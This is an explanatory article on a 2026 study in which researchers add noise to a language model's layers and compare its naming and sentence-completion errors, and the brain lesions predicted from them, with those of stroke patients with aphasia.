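# Damaging Language Models to Imitate Aphasia After Stroke

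## The November 2026 report and its background

In November 2026 a team at the University of South Carolina, led by the aphasia researcher Julius Fridriksson, reported in the journal *Patterns* that a deliberately damaged large language model, the kind of program behind AI chatbots, makes errors like those of stroke patients. The team disturbed the model one part at a time and gave it two of the tests that its patients take, naming pictures and completing sentences. The model's wrong answers fell into the same types as those of people with aphasia, the loss or impairment of language through brain damage. The researchers then worked out what brain damage would go with the model's errors. In about two thirds of the damaged versions (67% for naming, 68% for sentences), this damage was closer to the real damage of patients with similar errors than to that of patients picked at random.

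The university's work on the idea goes back further. In a September 2025 conference poster, *Replicating Aphasic Picture Naming in Large Language Models*, Desai, Yong and colleagues tested whether lesions in a language model can serve as a model of aphasia after stroke. Fridriksson's team put its own paper online in February 2026 as a preprint, a version researchers share before journal publication. The figures here come from that preprint, and the version in *Patterns* may differ.

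On 17 February, ALLT.AI announced the preprint in a press release, *ALLT.AI Publishes First-Ever Study Using Brain Lesion Data* (2026). The company described the procedure, which the team calls the Brain-LLM Unified Model (BLUM), as patented and its implications as a breakthrough. Fridriksson and a co-author declare in the preprint that they own stakes in ALLT.AI. An existing US patent covers the step from symptoms to brain damage, and Fridriksson and a colleague are the inventors on a provisional patent application of 3 February 2026 for methods in the study. These interests don't count against the data, but they are relevant when reading the company's claims about the work.

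### Aphasia

Speech and language are different, and a stroke can damage either. Speech is a motor skill that requires coordinated movement of the lips, tongue, larynx and breath. When a stroke weakens that control, the result is slurring, which doctors call dysarthria. A person with dysarthria alone can still find the right words and form sentences, and can write them down if their hand works. Aphasia affects the words and sentences themselves, so it tends to impair writing and reading as well as talking, and often listening too. Mayerhoff, in *Why the brain misunderstands speech after stroke*, attributes part of the listening problem in stroke patients with aphasia to the brain spending too little time processing ambiguous sounds.

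Nor is aphasia a loss of intelligence. Researchers at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, point out that people whose stroke has damaged the brain's language network often have severe language impairments while everything else is intact. Someone who cannot find the word "kettle" may know perfectly well what the thing is for and put it on to boil. ("Often" matters here, since a large stroke can take other abilities with it.)

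Clinicians learn a good deal from the wrong answers patients give when naming pictures. A patient who calls a drawing of a sheep a "goat" has made a semantic error, finding roughly the right meaning but choosing a related word. "Sheeb" would be a phonemic error, one that sounds like the target, and the patient has apparently found the right word but failed to produce its sounds correctly. Phonemic errors can also be real words, as when a patient says "sheep" for a drawing of a sheet.

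Two patients can therefore name equally many pictures correctly and still have quite different disorders. They differ in their error profiles, meaning the share of answers that falls into each error type. These types also include unrelated words and failures to answer. The entire South Carolina study relies on this measure because it can be calculated for both stroke patients and computer programs.

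### From damage to function

The team borrowed a line of reasoning that neurologists have used for more than 150 years. In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca described patients who had largely lost the ability to produce language, and whose brains after death showed damage in the lower part of the left frontal lobe. In 1874 the German neurologist Carl Wernicke linked trouble understanding language to damage further back, in the upper part of the left temporal lobe. If an ability fails when one region is damaged but survives when other regions are damaged, neurologists infer that the ability depends on that region. Without the second condition, any large injury that left a person worse at everything would seem to prove that language depended on the injured region.

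A scan of a healthy brain can show that a region is active while someone names pictures, but not whether naming depends on it. When the region is damaged, researchers can test whether the brain can do without it. For this reason, researchers since Broca and Wernicke have used aphasia to test theories of how the brain supports higher mental functions. *Enhancing Language Assessment and Rehabilitation* (2026) traces this history.

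The modern form of this reasoning is called lesion-symptom mapping, a lesion being an area of damage. Researchers now scan living patients instead of waiting for an autopsy. They outline each lesion, fit the outlines onto a common map of the brain, and check region by region whether people with more damage there do worse on a given test. With enough patients, they can distinguish the regions that matter for the test from those that just happened to be damaged in one person. Most such studies use patients at least six to twelve months after the stroke, when the early phase of recovery is over. Fridriksson and colleagues, whose study draws on 410 people with long-standing aphasia, regard lesion-symptom mapping as the gold standard for showing which parts of the brain cause which behaviour.

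It is a good standard but has some known weaknesses. Strokes follow the arteries, so neighbouring regions tend to die together and it can be hard to tell which of them mattered. Healthy regions may take over part of a lost function, which makes the damaged region look less important than it was. A lesion can also cut the connections of a distant region, disabling it even though it looks fine on the scan.

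The maps are still changing. *Where Does Language Originate in the Brain?* (Hashemi, 2026), published in the same month as the *Patterns* paper, reports on a study suggesting that Wernicke's area, which textbooks have long described as a centre for comprehension alone, is also important for producing speech. In 2025, Fridriksson and other researchers combined lesion maps with maps of gene activity. The University of South Carolina's *Breakthroughs in relationship between gene expression and language deficits in stroke patients* presents this work as a way to understand why language problems vary so much between patients.

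Most current accounts have replaced the two classical centres with networks. The best known is the dual-stream model of Gregory Hickok and David Poeppel. Its dorsal stream, or upper route, turns sounds into articulation. It links the junction of the left temporal and parietal lobes to areas of the frontal lobe that prepare movements, and people rely on it heavily when they repeat a word they have just heard. The ventral stream, or lower route, connects sounds with meanings and runs largely through the temporal lobe. The streams work in parallel, and their relative contributions depend on the task. As a rough rule under this model, the naming error "sheeb" points towards dorsal damage and "goat" towards ventral damage. The South Carolina team looked for the same division when it translated its language model's errors into brain damage.

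### What there is to damage in a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "She buttered the", for example, "toast" gets a high probability and "gravel" a very low one. The program selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Tokens are pieces of written text, so no step in this process corresponds to pronunciation.

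The calculation depends on weights, numbers that determine how strongly one quantity inside the model influences another. The model in the preprint has about 13 billion of them. During training, an automatic procedure goes through an enormous amount of human writing and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. Engineers don't decide which weights handle grammar and which handle the names of animals. Any such division would arise in training, and someone would have to discover it afterwards.

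The weights are arranged in layers, the processing stages of a transformer, which is the network design behind today's language models. This model has 40 layers and represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers. Each layer combines the list with information from earlier tokens, changes the numbers, and passes the result to the next layer. The model uses the last layer's output to make its prediction.

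To make a lesion, the researchers choose a layer and add random noise to some of its weights. The altered model still runs and usually still answers, but it makes more mistakes as the noise grows. Unlike a neurologist studying strokes, the researchers can choose the place and severity of the damage, know how the model performed beforehand, and repeat the experiment a few thousand times from the undamaged copy. However, the damaged model's weights stay fixed, so it does not reproduce the way a brain reorganises itself in the months after a stroke.

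### Why the team wanted an outside standard

Anyone with a copy of a language model can read every weight and intermediate result, but these billions of numbers do not explain how the model works. The field of interpretability tries to provide that explanation. Fridriksson and colleagues argue that the field has no independent way to tell a correct explanation from a merely plausible one, which is why they bring in stroke patients.

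Their complaint is easiest to see with the tools that interpretability researchers use most. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the numbers inside a layer. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it, just as a region of the brain can be active during a task and have no part in it. A sparse autoencoder breaks the internal numbers down into thousands of separate features, many of which look like recognisable concepts. They worry that a different breakdown might look equally sensible, and that the method provides no outside fact by which to choose between them.

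Researchers still disagree about the basic unit of explanation. Most current tools use learned features or directions in the space of a model's internal numbers, and few use individual neurons, the model's smallest processing elements. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that the field gave up on neurons too readily. The paper came out in the same week as much of the news coverage of the aphasia study. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. They tested their ideas partly by switching neurons off, so interpretability researchers also run causal experiments. Fridriksson's team adds a standard of comparison from outside the model.

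The preprint gives an example of how data from stroke patients might be used to check a claim about a model. Suppose someone concludes from internal measurements that a model's middle layers encode meaning. Researchers could test this by damaging those layers and examining the errors. If the claim is right, semantic errors should predominate, and the brain damage that accompanies such errors in patients should lie mainly in the ventral stream. If the errors are a jumble that matches no coherent lesion, there is reason to doubt the claim.

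This seems a reasonable test, but only half of it needs patient data. Researchers can tell from the model's answers alone whether damage to the middle layers produces semantic errors. The patient data come in at the next step, and how much they add depends on whether a patient and a model that both answer "goat" do so for related reasons. If they don't, we can learn rather little about transformers from a century and a half of neurology. The team acknowledges this gap, concluding only that damaged models and patients behave similarly and leaving for later work whether their internal organisation is also similar.

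### Public statements and headlines

*Así estudian los científicos el lenguaje de la IA como si* (2026), a report published on 20 November by the Spanish news agency Europa Press, contains the fullest collection of the team's remarks to the press. In it, Fridriksson gives a practical reason for the work: organisations are using these models where failure has consequences, and nobody can explain well why a given system fails in the way it does. The team also had a scientific reason. Language models learn from human language, which aphasia disturbs, so the researchers wanted to see whether a model with altered layers would produce something that resembled aphasia on the same clinical tests the patients took.

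Fridriksson also told the press that comparisons between human and artificial language had until now been almost entirely correlational, and that this approach establishes cause and effect for the first time. The study does show cause and effect within the model, because the researchers damaged it themselves and the errors followed. But the link from the model to the brain is still a resemblance between patterns, which the team measured with a correlation coefficient. He also described the paper as the first to use the methods of clinical neurology "in this way". Whether that is true depends a good deal on how narrowly the phrase is read.

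His co-author Roger Newman-Norlund went further, saying that language models make errors of language, cognition and comprehension very similar to those people make. The preprint supports a narrower claim, because the researchers tested only one model, on tasks that call for a word or a short answer. They list speech comprehension, syntax and non-verbal thinking among the things still to be examined.

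The most important sentence in the coverage is probably Fridriksson's own qualification that the paper suggests a correspondence between patterns of failure, not between actual structures. Several outlets repeated it. The French article *Pourquoi des chercheurs « blessent » l’IA pour étudier son langage* (24matins, 2026) included it and put the headline's verb, "wound", in quotation marks. In Russia, *Нейросетям устроили искусственный инсульт. ИИ начал забывать, как говорить* (Antipov, 2026) described the match rates as preliminary and added that similar symptoms do not prove that people and machines process language alike.

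Antipov's headline describes an artificial stroke for neural networks and an AI that began to forget how to speak. "Stroke" is accurate for the cause of the patients' aphasia, but only loosely describes what the researchers did to the model. A stroke kills a connected piece of tissue that depends on a blocked or burst artery, and a model has nothing that corresponds to an artery. The researchers applied noise to a random selection of units within a layer. The model had never spoken, and its errors were wrong written words.

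ALLT.AI's February headline made a stronger claim, that the study used brain lesions to decode how AI processes language. Decoding would require knowing what the layers compute, and the preprint leaves open whether damaged models and patients share anything beyond the pattern of their mistakes. Referring to a model's "language circuits" would go even further, because a circuit in interpretability research is a particular set of connected parts that carries out one operation, and random noise across a layer is too coarse to isolate one.

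## Predicting brain damage from patients' speech errors

To predict the brain damage that would correspond to a language model's mistakes, the South Carolina team first needed a way to predict brain damage from people's mistakes. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, the preprint behind the *Patterns* article. They tested people with aphasia, sorted the wrong answers into types, measured the lesions on brain scans, and fitted equations that predict the lesions from the answers. The equations are based only on patient data, but any weakness in them carries over to all the team's later work with language models.

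### Patients and tests

The 410 patients mentioned in the preprint's abstract come from an archive at the university's Aphasia Lab, but the analysis left out about half of them. Scans confirmed that the participants had strokes in the left hemisphere only, and all were proficient in English before the stroke. The final sample had 214 patients for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion.

The analysis excluded some patients because nobody had transcribed their individual errors, and others because their lesion data were insufficient. A map in the supplement combines the lesions of 301 people, which suggests that 109 had no usable scan and that most of the other exclusions were due to missing transcripts. The remaining patients, about 200, are still a large sample for lesion-symptom mapping, but they all come from one research centre. They may also differ from the excluded patients,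 for example if the lab transcribed errors in only some of its projects.

The team used the Philadelphia Naming Test, in which patients name 175 simple drawings. A patient who sees a cat should say "cat". The researchers chose naming because trouble finding words, or anomia, is the hallmark of aphasia and occurs in every subtype and at every level of severity.

The ten sentence items come from the Western Aphasia Battery-Revised, a broader examination that also covers comprehension, repetition and spontaneous speech. In some items the patient finishes a sentence, and in others the patient answers a short question. Typical prompts of this kind are "The grass is..." and "What do you write with?" The preprint reports both types as sentence completion. These items suit a language model because they resemble its usual task of predicting the next word.

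Error profiles from the sentence test are bound to be noisier because it has only ten items, while the other test has 175. One answer shifts a patient's profile by ten percentage points on the sentence test and by about half a point on the other, so a single lapse of attention can make a patient's sentence profile look quite different.

### Sorting the answers

The team classified every response with a decision tree, a fixed series of questions. The first question was whether the patient gave an answer. Staying silent until time ran out and saying "I don't know" both counted as no-response errors. The second was whether the answer was a real English word. A real word was correct if it matched the target or an accepted synonym. If it was wrong, the team compared it with the target in meaning and sound.

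The check for meaning uses two databases. The Florida association norms record the words that come to people's minds when they see a given word. The other database lists words that belong to similar categories, such as "sheep" and "goat". If either database links the answer to the target, the answer counts as related to the target.

For the sound check, a program looks up both words' pronunciations in a dictionary from Carnegie Mellon University. It then counts the fewest sounds it would have to add, drop or replace to turn one word into the other. Words that share at least 50% of their sounds count as similar.

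The team classifies a wrong real word by comparing it with the target word. The error is semantic if the two are related only in meaning, formal if they only sound similar, mixed if both are true, and unrelated if neither is. Invented words have no meaning to compare, so the team looks only at their overlap with the target in sounds or letters. An invented word with at least 50% overlap is a nonword error, and one with less is a neologism. The team then merges formal and nonword errors into the phonemic category.

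The first four answers in this table are the preprint's own examples, and the fifth is invented.

| Target | Answer | Real word? | Related in meaning? | Shared sounds | Error type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sheep | goat | yes | yes | 0 of 3 | semantic |
| cat | rat | yes | yes | 2 of 3 | mixed |
| sheet | sheep | yes | no | 2 of 3 | phonemic (formal) |
| sheep | sheeb | no | – | 2 of 3 | phonemic (nonword) |
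| sheep | chair | yes | no | 0 of 3 | unrelated |

The preprint's overview figure labels "ship" for "sheep" as a mixed error. Under the rules it should be phonemic, since the two words aren't obviously related in meaning. This is presumably a mistake in the illustration that doesn't affect the data.

The 50% rule is stricter for short words. An answer still counts as similar if the patient gets four sounds wrong in an eight-sound word, but only one in a three-sound word. The same underlying difficulty with sounds could therefore produce phonemic errors on long words and neologisms on short ones.

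Two human raters, a speech-language pathologist and a linguist, also classified all the responses independently and settled their differences by discussion. The automatic system agreed with their final labels on more than 97% of the 908 errors, differing on 27. Most disagreements were over borderline answers, especially those that could be either semantic or unrelated. Such disagreements are to be expected, because the databases may lack a connection that a person sees at once.

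That is good agreement, but the raters were applying the same decision tree. The agreement shows that the program follows the rules reliably, but not whether the rules separate errors by their causes. The most common error on both tests was giving no answer. A patient who says nothing when shown a drawing of a sheep may have failed to recognise the drawing, access its meaning, find the word or assemble its sounds. These failures can involve different parts of the brain, but they all count as the same type of error in the profile.

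### Measuring the lesions

A neurologist outlined each lesion by hand on a type of MRI scan that shows old stroke damage clearly. Since brains differ in size and shape, software then stretched each scan to fit a standard brain. A large lesion can distort the fit because the software matches damaged areas to healthy tissue, so the team temporarily filled each lesion with a mirror image of the same area on the other side of the brain. This works only if the other side is intact, as it was in these patients.

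The researchers then laid a Johns Hopkins University atlas, which divides the brain into 189 regions, over the standard brain. For each region, they calculated the lesion load, the proportion of its volume that lay inside the outline. A load of 0 means the stroke spared the region, 0.25 means it destroyed a quarter of it, and 1 means it destroyed all of it.

The equations use only 24 regions, all in the left hemisphere, which the team chose in advance from earlier research on language. They include parts of the frontal, parietal and upper temporal lobes that the team assigns to the dorsal stream, and parts of the middle and lower temporal lobe that it assigns to the ventral stream. Three of the regions are bundles of nerve fibres. One of these, the superior longitudinal fasciculus, runs between the frontal lobe and regions further back and is a main connection of the dorsal stream.

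Choosing the regions beforehand prevents researchers from searching through all 189 and reporting whichever happen to work. It also means the equations can predict damage only in regions that earlier studies had linked to language, whatever speech errors a patient makes.

### From errors to lesions

Most lesion-symptom mapping starts with the damage and looks for its effects. Here the team worked in the opposite direction, with a separate linear regression for each region:

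*predicted lesion load = a + b₁ × semantic share + b₂ × phonemic share + ... + b₆ × unrelated share*

The fitting procedure chooses the numbers *a* and *b* that bring the predictions as close as possible to the patients' real lesion loads. Suppose that for one region, *a* were 0.15, the *b* for phonemic errors were 0.6, and all the others were zero. For a patient whose answers were 30% phonemic errors, the equation would predict that the stroke had destroyed 33% of the region (0.15 + 0.6 × 0.3). A patient's predicted lesion consists of 24 such predictions, one for each region.

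An equation can look accurate simply because it fits the quirks of the patients used to create it. The team therefore used leave-one-out testing. For picture naming, it set aside one of the 214 patients, fitted the equations to the other 213, and predicted the lesion of the patient left out. It repeated this for every patient, then fitted a final set of equations to all the patients for later use on the language model's errors.

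The researchers measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation between patients that the predictions account for. For picture naming, R² was highest in the superior longitudinal fasciculus (0.26), followed by the posterior middle temporal gyrus and the superior temporal gyrus (0.22 each) and the posterior superior temporal gyrus (0.21). (A gyrus is a ridge on the brain's surface.) For sentence completion, R² was again highest in the superior longitudinal fasciculus (0.21), followed by the posterior middle temporal gyrus (0.15) and the posterior superior temporal gyrus (0.14).

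Even in the best-predicted region, the error profiles leave 74% of the variation in damage unexplained for naming and 79% for sentence completion. Compared with guessing the average lesion load for every patient, using the profiles reduces the typical prediction error by about 14% for naming and 11% for sentence completion.

Fridriksson and colleagues describe this accuracy as moderate to high. An R² of 0.26 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, which is respectable for behavioural data. It shows that error profiles carry some information about lesions, but it is far too weak to locate an individual patient's stroke.

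Part of the shortfall probably comes from the tests. In all three regions where damage was predicted well from both tests, the predictions from sentence completion were less accurate, as one would expect from profiles based on ten answers, though the sample was also somewhat smaller. A more flexible equation doesn't seem to help. Support vector regression, a machine-learning method, gave similar results, though the linear equations were slightly more accurate in most regions.

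Predictions in the more usual direction, from brain damage to language, aren't very accurate either. *Cortical hierarchy and aphasia severity* (Rangus, Busby and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the preprint, used lesions to explain the overall severity of aphasia in 236 people. It considered the size of each lesion and the position of the damaged regions in a hierarchy that runs from sensation and movement to more abstract functions. Its best model had an adjusted R² of 0.426, while the preprint cites earlier studies that got above 0.6. All of these studies predict a single score from detailed scans, whereas the South Carolina equations have the harder task of predicting 24 lesion loads from six error shares.

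Since every predicted lesion comes from the same six shares, predicted lesions can differ from one another in at most six independent ways, while real strokes vary much more freely. The predictions also stay close to the average. With an R² of 0.26, predicted lesion loads spread out only about half as much as real ones, so two people with very different strokes may get rather similar predicted lesions.

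### Arteries, lesion size and overlapping errors

At the group level, the patient data show the familiar division between the dorsal and ventral streams. The team tested each region separately for links between damage and each type of error. Formal errors and neologisms were associated with damage in dorsal regions, including the lower frontal lobe and the superior longitudinal fasciculus. Semantic and mixed errors were associated with damage in ventral regions such as the middle and lower temporal gyri.

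The researchers also ranked the 24 regions by how strongly damage there was associated with each error type, and compared the rankings from the two tests. The rankings correlated at 0.72 for formal errors and 0.65 for semantic errors, but only 0.21 for neologisms and 0.11 for unrelated words. The agreement on formal and semantic errors is encouraging because the tests use different materials. The regions most strongly associated with unrelated words, however, depend heavily on which test is used.

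A blocked artery often destroys neighbouring regions together, which makes it harder to tell which of them caused an error. Suppose that region A assembles speech sounds, neighbouring region B does something else, and most strokes that damage one also damage the other. Patients with damage to B will then make many phonemic errors, so the equation fitted for B will predict damage from those errors. The prediction may be accurate, since B probably is damaged, even though B does not cause the errors. A predicted lesion therefore shows where patients with a certain error profile tend to have damage, and some of that damage may not contribute to the errors.

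The team's results suggest that this overlap is considerable. The team found far fewer regions when it used a method that enters several into one equation and keeps only those that add something new than when it tested them one at a time. The method most often kept the posterior superior temporal gyrus, the precentral gyrus and the posterior insula. The team suggests these could be especially important hubs. They may be, but when two regions are nearly always damaged together, chance can decide which one the method keeps.

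Earlier researchers had the same problem and less evidence. According to The Transmitter's *Wired for words*, a book extract, the neurologist Norman Geschwind and others could not be sure which part of the temporal lobe was critical, or whether the critical region was in the neighbouring parietal lobe instead. Functional brain imaging later gave lesion researchers a much better idea of where to look.

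The equations also contain no term for the size of the stroke. A large stroke damages many regions at once and tends to leave the patient with more errors of every kind, including many unanswered items. An equation that captured only the link between unanswered items and lesion size would still predict higher lesion loads for the right patients in region after region, and so achieve a positive R² without any information about location. The preprint notes that its predictions were generally better for larger regions and for those that strokes damage more often, and attributes this to greater statistical power. That may well be right, but it remains unclear how much of the 0.26 reflects the stroke's location and how much reflects its size.

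A single region can also be linked to several kinds of error. *Partial least squares multimodal analysis of brain network correlates of language deficits* examined four subtests of the Western Aphasia Battery and found that damage around the large groove above the temporal lobe correlated with worse scores on all of them (−0.15 to −0.43). A table in *Computational Neuroanatomy of Language* links semantic as well as phonemic errors to the supramarginal gyrus and the precentral gyrus, although both regions belong to the dorsal stream. So saying "goat" for "sheep" makes ventral damage more likely, but it doesn't rule out damage elsewhere.

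### The 2026 findings on Wernicke's area

Wernicke's area is one of the regions that the equations predict best. A group led by the neurosurgeon Edward Chang at the University of California, San Francisco, recently found that it also helps to produce speech. In *A neural code for generative speech production in human Wernicke’s area*, Silva, Leonard and colleagues (2026) argue that one part of the area, in the left posterior superior temporal gyrus, generates words before people say them. Previously, the usual explanation for why Wernicke's patients spoke in a jumble, as well as having trouble understanding others, was that they could not follow what they were saying and so failed to notice their mistakes.

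The group recorded brain activity in 28 people, according to ABC Color's *Descubren una región cerebral vinculada a la producción del lenguaje hablado* (2026). The experiments relied on patients who needed brain surgery for tumours or epilepsy, since surgeons routinely test language areas to avoid damaging them. National Geographic's *A New Clue to Where Speech Originates in the Brain* (2026) reports that when patients recited a sentence, neurons in the area became active about a quarter of a second before each word. When the researchers disrupted that activity during surgery, the patients struggled to get their words out.

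The timing matters because a region that only monitored speech should respond after the word has begun. Müge Özker Sertel, a neuroscientist at Radboud University who did not take part, told the magazine that the timing strengthens the case that the region helps generate words. The disruption experiment adds causal evidence, and the researchers also analysed the effects of lesions. The neurons seemed to encode whole words instead of single sounds or syllables, and their signal was stronger for a complex word like "caterpillar" than for "cat".

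The idea already had some support. In *Transient selective aphasia in highly proficient bilinguals triggered by electrical stimulation*, participants had trouble finding words when researchers stimulated their left superior temporal gyrus as they completed sentences by naming pictures. Mass General's *How Does the Brain Transform Thoughts into Spoken Words?* reports that the posterior part of this gyrus plays different roles in speaking and understanding, and that during speech it helps select the right word form. The textbook account of comprehension was also in doubt. Grant's *New Human Brain Language Map* reports on a Northwestern University study that placed the understanding of word meanings further forward in the temporal lobe.

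The equations hold whatever the region turns out to do, because they only describe which errors and which lesions occur together. But interpreting them is less certain. Fridriksson's team counts the superior temporal gyrus as part of the dorsal stream, which the team associates with speech sounds. If part of the gyrus prepares whole words, damage there may cause people to choose the wrong word as well as to garble the right one, and predicted damage in the dorsal stream would then be weaker evidence of a problem with sounds.

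Leigh Hochberg, a neurologist at Mass General Brigham who was not involved in Chang's study, expects that assigning one function to one circled area of the brain will prove "a substantial oversimplification". Researchers acquired that habit largely by studying injuries. Still, Chang's group also used lesions, and lesion evidence seems most convincing when combined with recordings and stimulation, as it was in their study. The South Carolina equations use only lesions and speech errors.

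The new work may also help explain why the predictions are not more accurate. The word-producing area ranges from the size of a bean to the size of a nickel, and National Geographic suggests this is why some people have a stroke nearby without developing speech problems. The boundaries in an atlas are the same for everyone. A stroke that destroys 30% of the posterior superior temporal gyrus could destroy the whole word-producing area in one patient and miss it in another, but both patients would have a lesion load of 0.3 in the regression.

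## Damaging the language model and recording its errors

The equations predict a lesion from any error profile, so the South Carolina team next needed error profiles from a language model. The team sorted the damaged model's answers with the same decision tree it had used for the patients.

### The model

The model, LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B, accepts pictures as well as text. A vision encoder turns a picture into numbers, and a small module converts these into the form the language model uses for tokens. The language model, Vicuna, then writes the answer. Vicuna is a version of Meta's LLaMA that other researchers trained further to hold conversations.

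Patients name drawings, so the model must also accept images as input. A text-only model would need a second program to describe each drawing, and it would be unclear which program had caused a wrong answer. Fridriksson and colleagues also needed unrestricted access to the weights, which ruled out the large commercial models.

The team damaged only Vicuna. Several of its members used the same model in a follow-up and also left the vision encoder undamaged. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, compare this with aphasia, in which people can usually still recognise the object they cannot name. The undamaged model named 158 of the 175 test pictures correctly. Yang and colleagues accepted only the expected label, so some of the 17 misses may have been reasonable synonyms. They excluded those 17 pictures from the damage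 experiments so that later errors would come from the damage.

The preprint calls the model state-of-the-art, which was no longer true in February 2026. The LLaVA developers trained it in December 2023, according to its model card. In May 2024, they wrote on the project's blog that open models with stronger language ability, such as LLaMA3 and Qwen-1.5, had recently appeared (LLaVA, 2024). Yang and colleagues say more modestly that it was the most capable fully open model of its kind when they began. An old model is good enough to test whether a transformer can make errors like a patient's at all. Findings about particular layers are less likely to apply to newer models, which may differ in number of layers or internal design.

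### Adding noise to the weights

To damage a layer, the team multiplies each selected weight by a random factor:

*w′ = w × (1 + ε)*

Here *w* is the original weight and *w′* is the damaged one. For each weight, the computer draws a new random number ε (epsilon) from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ (sigma). A larger σ changes the weights more.

A weight of 0.40 shrinks to 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.08 if ε is −0.8 and grows to 0.40 × 1.8 = 0.72 if ε is +0.8. If ε is −1.5, it becomes 0.40 × (−0.5) = −0.20, so an input that used to push a value up now pushes it down. A weight changes sign whenever ε falls below −1, which happens to about 2% of the selected weights when σ is 0.5, 16% when σ is 1, and 30% when σ is 1.9.

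An alternative to adding noise is to delete the weights by setting them to zero, which changes each weight by its own size. Noise typically changes a weight by σ times its size, so when σ is above 1, the change is typically larger than with deletion.

Noise does less harm than this suggests because random changes partly cancel out. Suppose a value inside the model is the sum of 100 weighted inputs that contribute 1 each. Deleting all 100 weights brings the total from 100 to 0. Noise with σ = 1 leaves it between 90 and 110 about two-thirds of the time. In a real model, some contributions are positive and others negative, so the total is smaller relative to the noise and the protection is weaker. Still, this cancellation helps explain how a layer can keep working after such large changes to its weights.

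Yang and colleagues consider noise more biologically plausible than deletion because the damaged part of the model still partly works. That fits a brain region that a stroke has only partly destroyed. But the dead tissue sends no signals, and deletion imitates that more closely.

They also had a practical reason for choosing noise. In an early comparison with 81 patients, noise reproduced all seven counts in a patient's naming profile (correct answers and six types of error), within a set tolerance, for 37% of the patients. Two versions of deletion did so for 27% and 7%. A second table in the same supplement gives higher figures, but noise still does best. The difference between the two versions of deletion is odd, because both silence the chosen units completely and should have had much the same effect. The comparison also used only six to ten random draws per method, so it is rather weak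 evidence that noise imitates a stroke better.

### 7,200 damaged models

Each damage condition combines a layer, a share of weights and a noise level. The team used all 40 layers, nine shares from 10% to 90%, and 20 noise levels from 0 to 1.9 in steps of 0.1, which makes 40 × 9 × 20 = 7,200 models. A noise level of 0 changes nothing, so 360 of these are identical to the original and the other 6,840 are damaged.

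The "share of weights" is really a share of a layer's 5,120 units. Yang and colleagues define a unit as one position in the list of numbers that represents a token. When the program selects a unit, it adds noise to all the layer's weights that are aligned with that position. A 10% condition therefore adds noise to all the weights aligned with 512 units. The preprint is less clear about which weights receive noise. According to one sentence in its supplement, the noise goes into the attention weights, which bring in information from earlier tokens, but according to another, it can go into any of a layer's weights.

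A layer holds roughly a fortieth of the model's weights, so even the 90% conditions disturb only a little over 2% of the model. Each condition also damages only one layer, so the sweep doesn't imitate the way strokes routinely spread across the borders between brain regions.

The preprint's sweep produced one model per combination. Another random draw at the same setting would damage different units and might give different errors, so a single condition is weak evidence on its own. An average over the 180 conditions for a layer is more reliable. The follow-up made 50 versions of each of its 4,000 settings, for a total of 200,000 damaged models, but it used only strong noise, with σ from 1.1 to 2.0.

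### Prompting and scoring

For the sentence test, the team based its prompt on the instructions that patients get and added some for the model, such as to answer with no more than one word. The program then recorded the first word of the answer, skipping extra text such as a repeat of the question. If the item was "The grass is..." and the model wrote "The grass is green", the program would record "green". For the pictures, Yang and colleagues asked the model what was shown and told it to answer with a single word.

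In the sentence test, the model always chose the most probable token, so the same damaged model gives the same answer every time. This also hides slight damage, because an error appears only when another token becomes more probable than the correct one. If noise lowers the probability of "green" from 90% to 60%, the model still answers "green" and the item counts as correct.

Recording only one word can misrepresent an answer that isn't an attempt at the name. For example, someone who cannot find the word "kettle" may say "thing for boiling water". The follow-up's scheme counts such a description as no response, but a program that looks only at "thing" would classify it as an unrelated word.

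Yang and colleagues measured how often such mistakes happen. Experts labelled 3,160 of the model's answers, and two rule-based programs classified the same answers. Neither program identified any of the no-response answers. Both labelled most of these (66% and 60%) as unrelated words and many of the rest as semantic errors. When the researchers replaced the older program with a trained classifier, the share of all answers classified as unrelated words fell from 24% to 10%, and the share classified as no response rose from 0% to 12%.

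The preprint's scoring program is also rule-based, and it uses the same pronunciation dictionary as one of the two that failed. It found many no-response errors, presumably the blank ones, so it can't have failed as badly. But some of the errors it classified as unrelated, and perhaps a few it classified as semantic, may be failures to answer.

### Errors as the damage grows

When the team added a small amount of noise to 10–20% of a layer, the model still answered nearly everything correctly. At 30–50%, semantic and unrelated errors were the most common mistakes. At 60–90%, the model increasingly gave no response. Fridriksson and colleagues liken this to severe aphasia, in which patients often fail to produce any word.

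The parallel is real but not very surprising. Almost any system that breaks down gradually can be expected to make near misses when moderately damaged and give no answer when severely damaged, because even calling a sheep a "goat" requires the system to work fairly well.

The follow-up also found a gradual decline, from 96.5% correct at the lightest damage to 0.6% at the heaviest, but with a different mixture of errors on the way. At moderate noise the model often produced invented words. The paper gives some examples of its mistakes:

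| Picture | Answer | Error type | Layer | Share of units | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| peas | corn | semantic | 4 | 10% | 1.4 |
| pen | pencil | mixed | 0 | 10% | 1.1 |
| pear | pair | formal | 1 | 10% | 1.1 |
| tractor | ideas | unrelated | 10 | 50% | 1.4 |
| tractor | sassd | neologism | 23 | 40% | 2.0 |

The model gave "corn" for peas, an error a patient could easily make. It also gave "pair" for pear, which counts as an error only because the model writes its answers. A patient who said "pair" aloud would get the point, since the two words sound the same.

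Yang and colleagues also counted the error types in almost 37 million answers from all their damaged models, and reported average scores for 278 patients on the same naming test. Overall accuracy was not far apart, at 40% for the models and 47% for the patients. Leaving out the correct answers, the errors break down as follows:

| Error type | Patients' errors | Damaged models' errors |
|---|---|---|
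| No response | 42% | 45% |
| Invented words | 15% | 35% |
| Formal (real word with a similar sound) | 22% | 4% |
| Unrelated | 12% | 11% |
| Semantic | 8% | 4% |
| Mixed | 2% | 2% |

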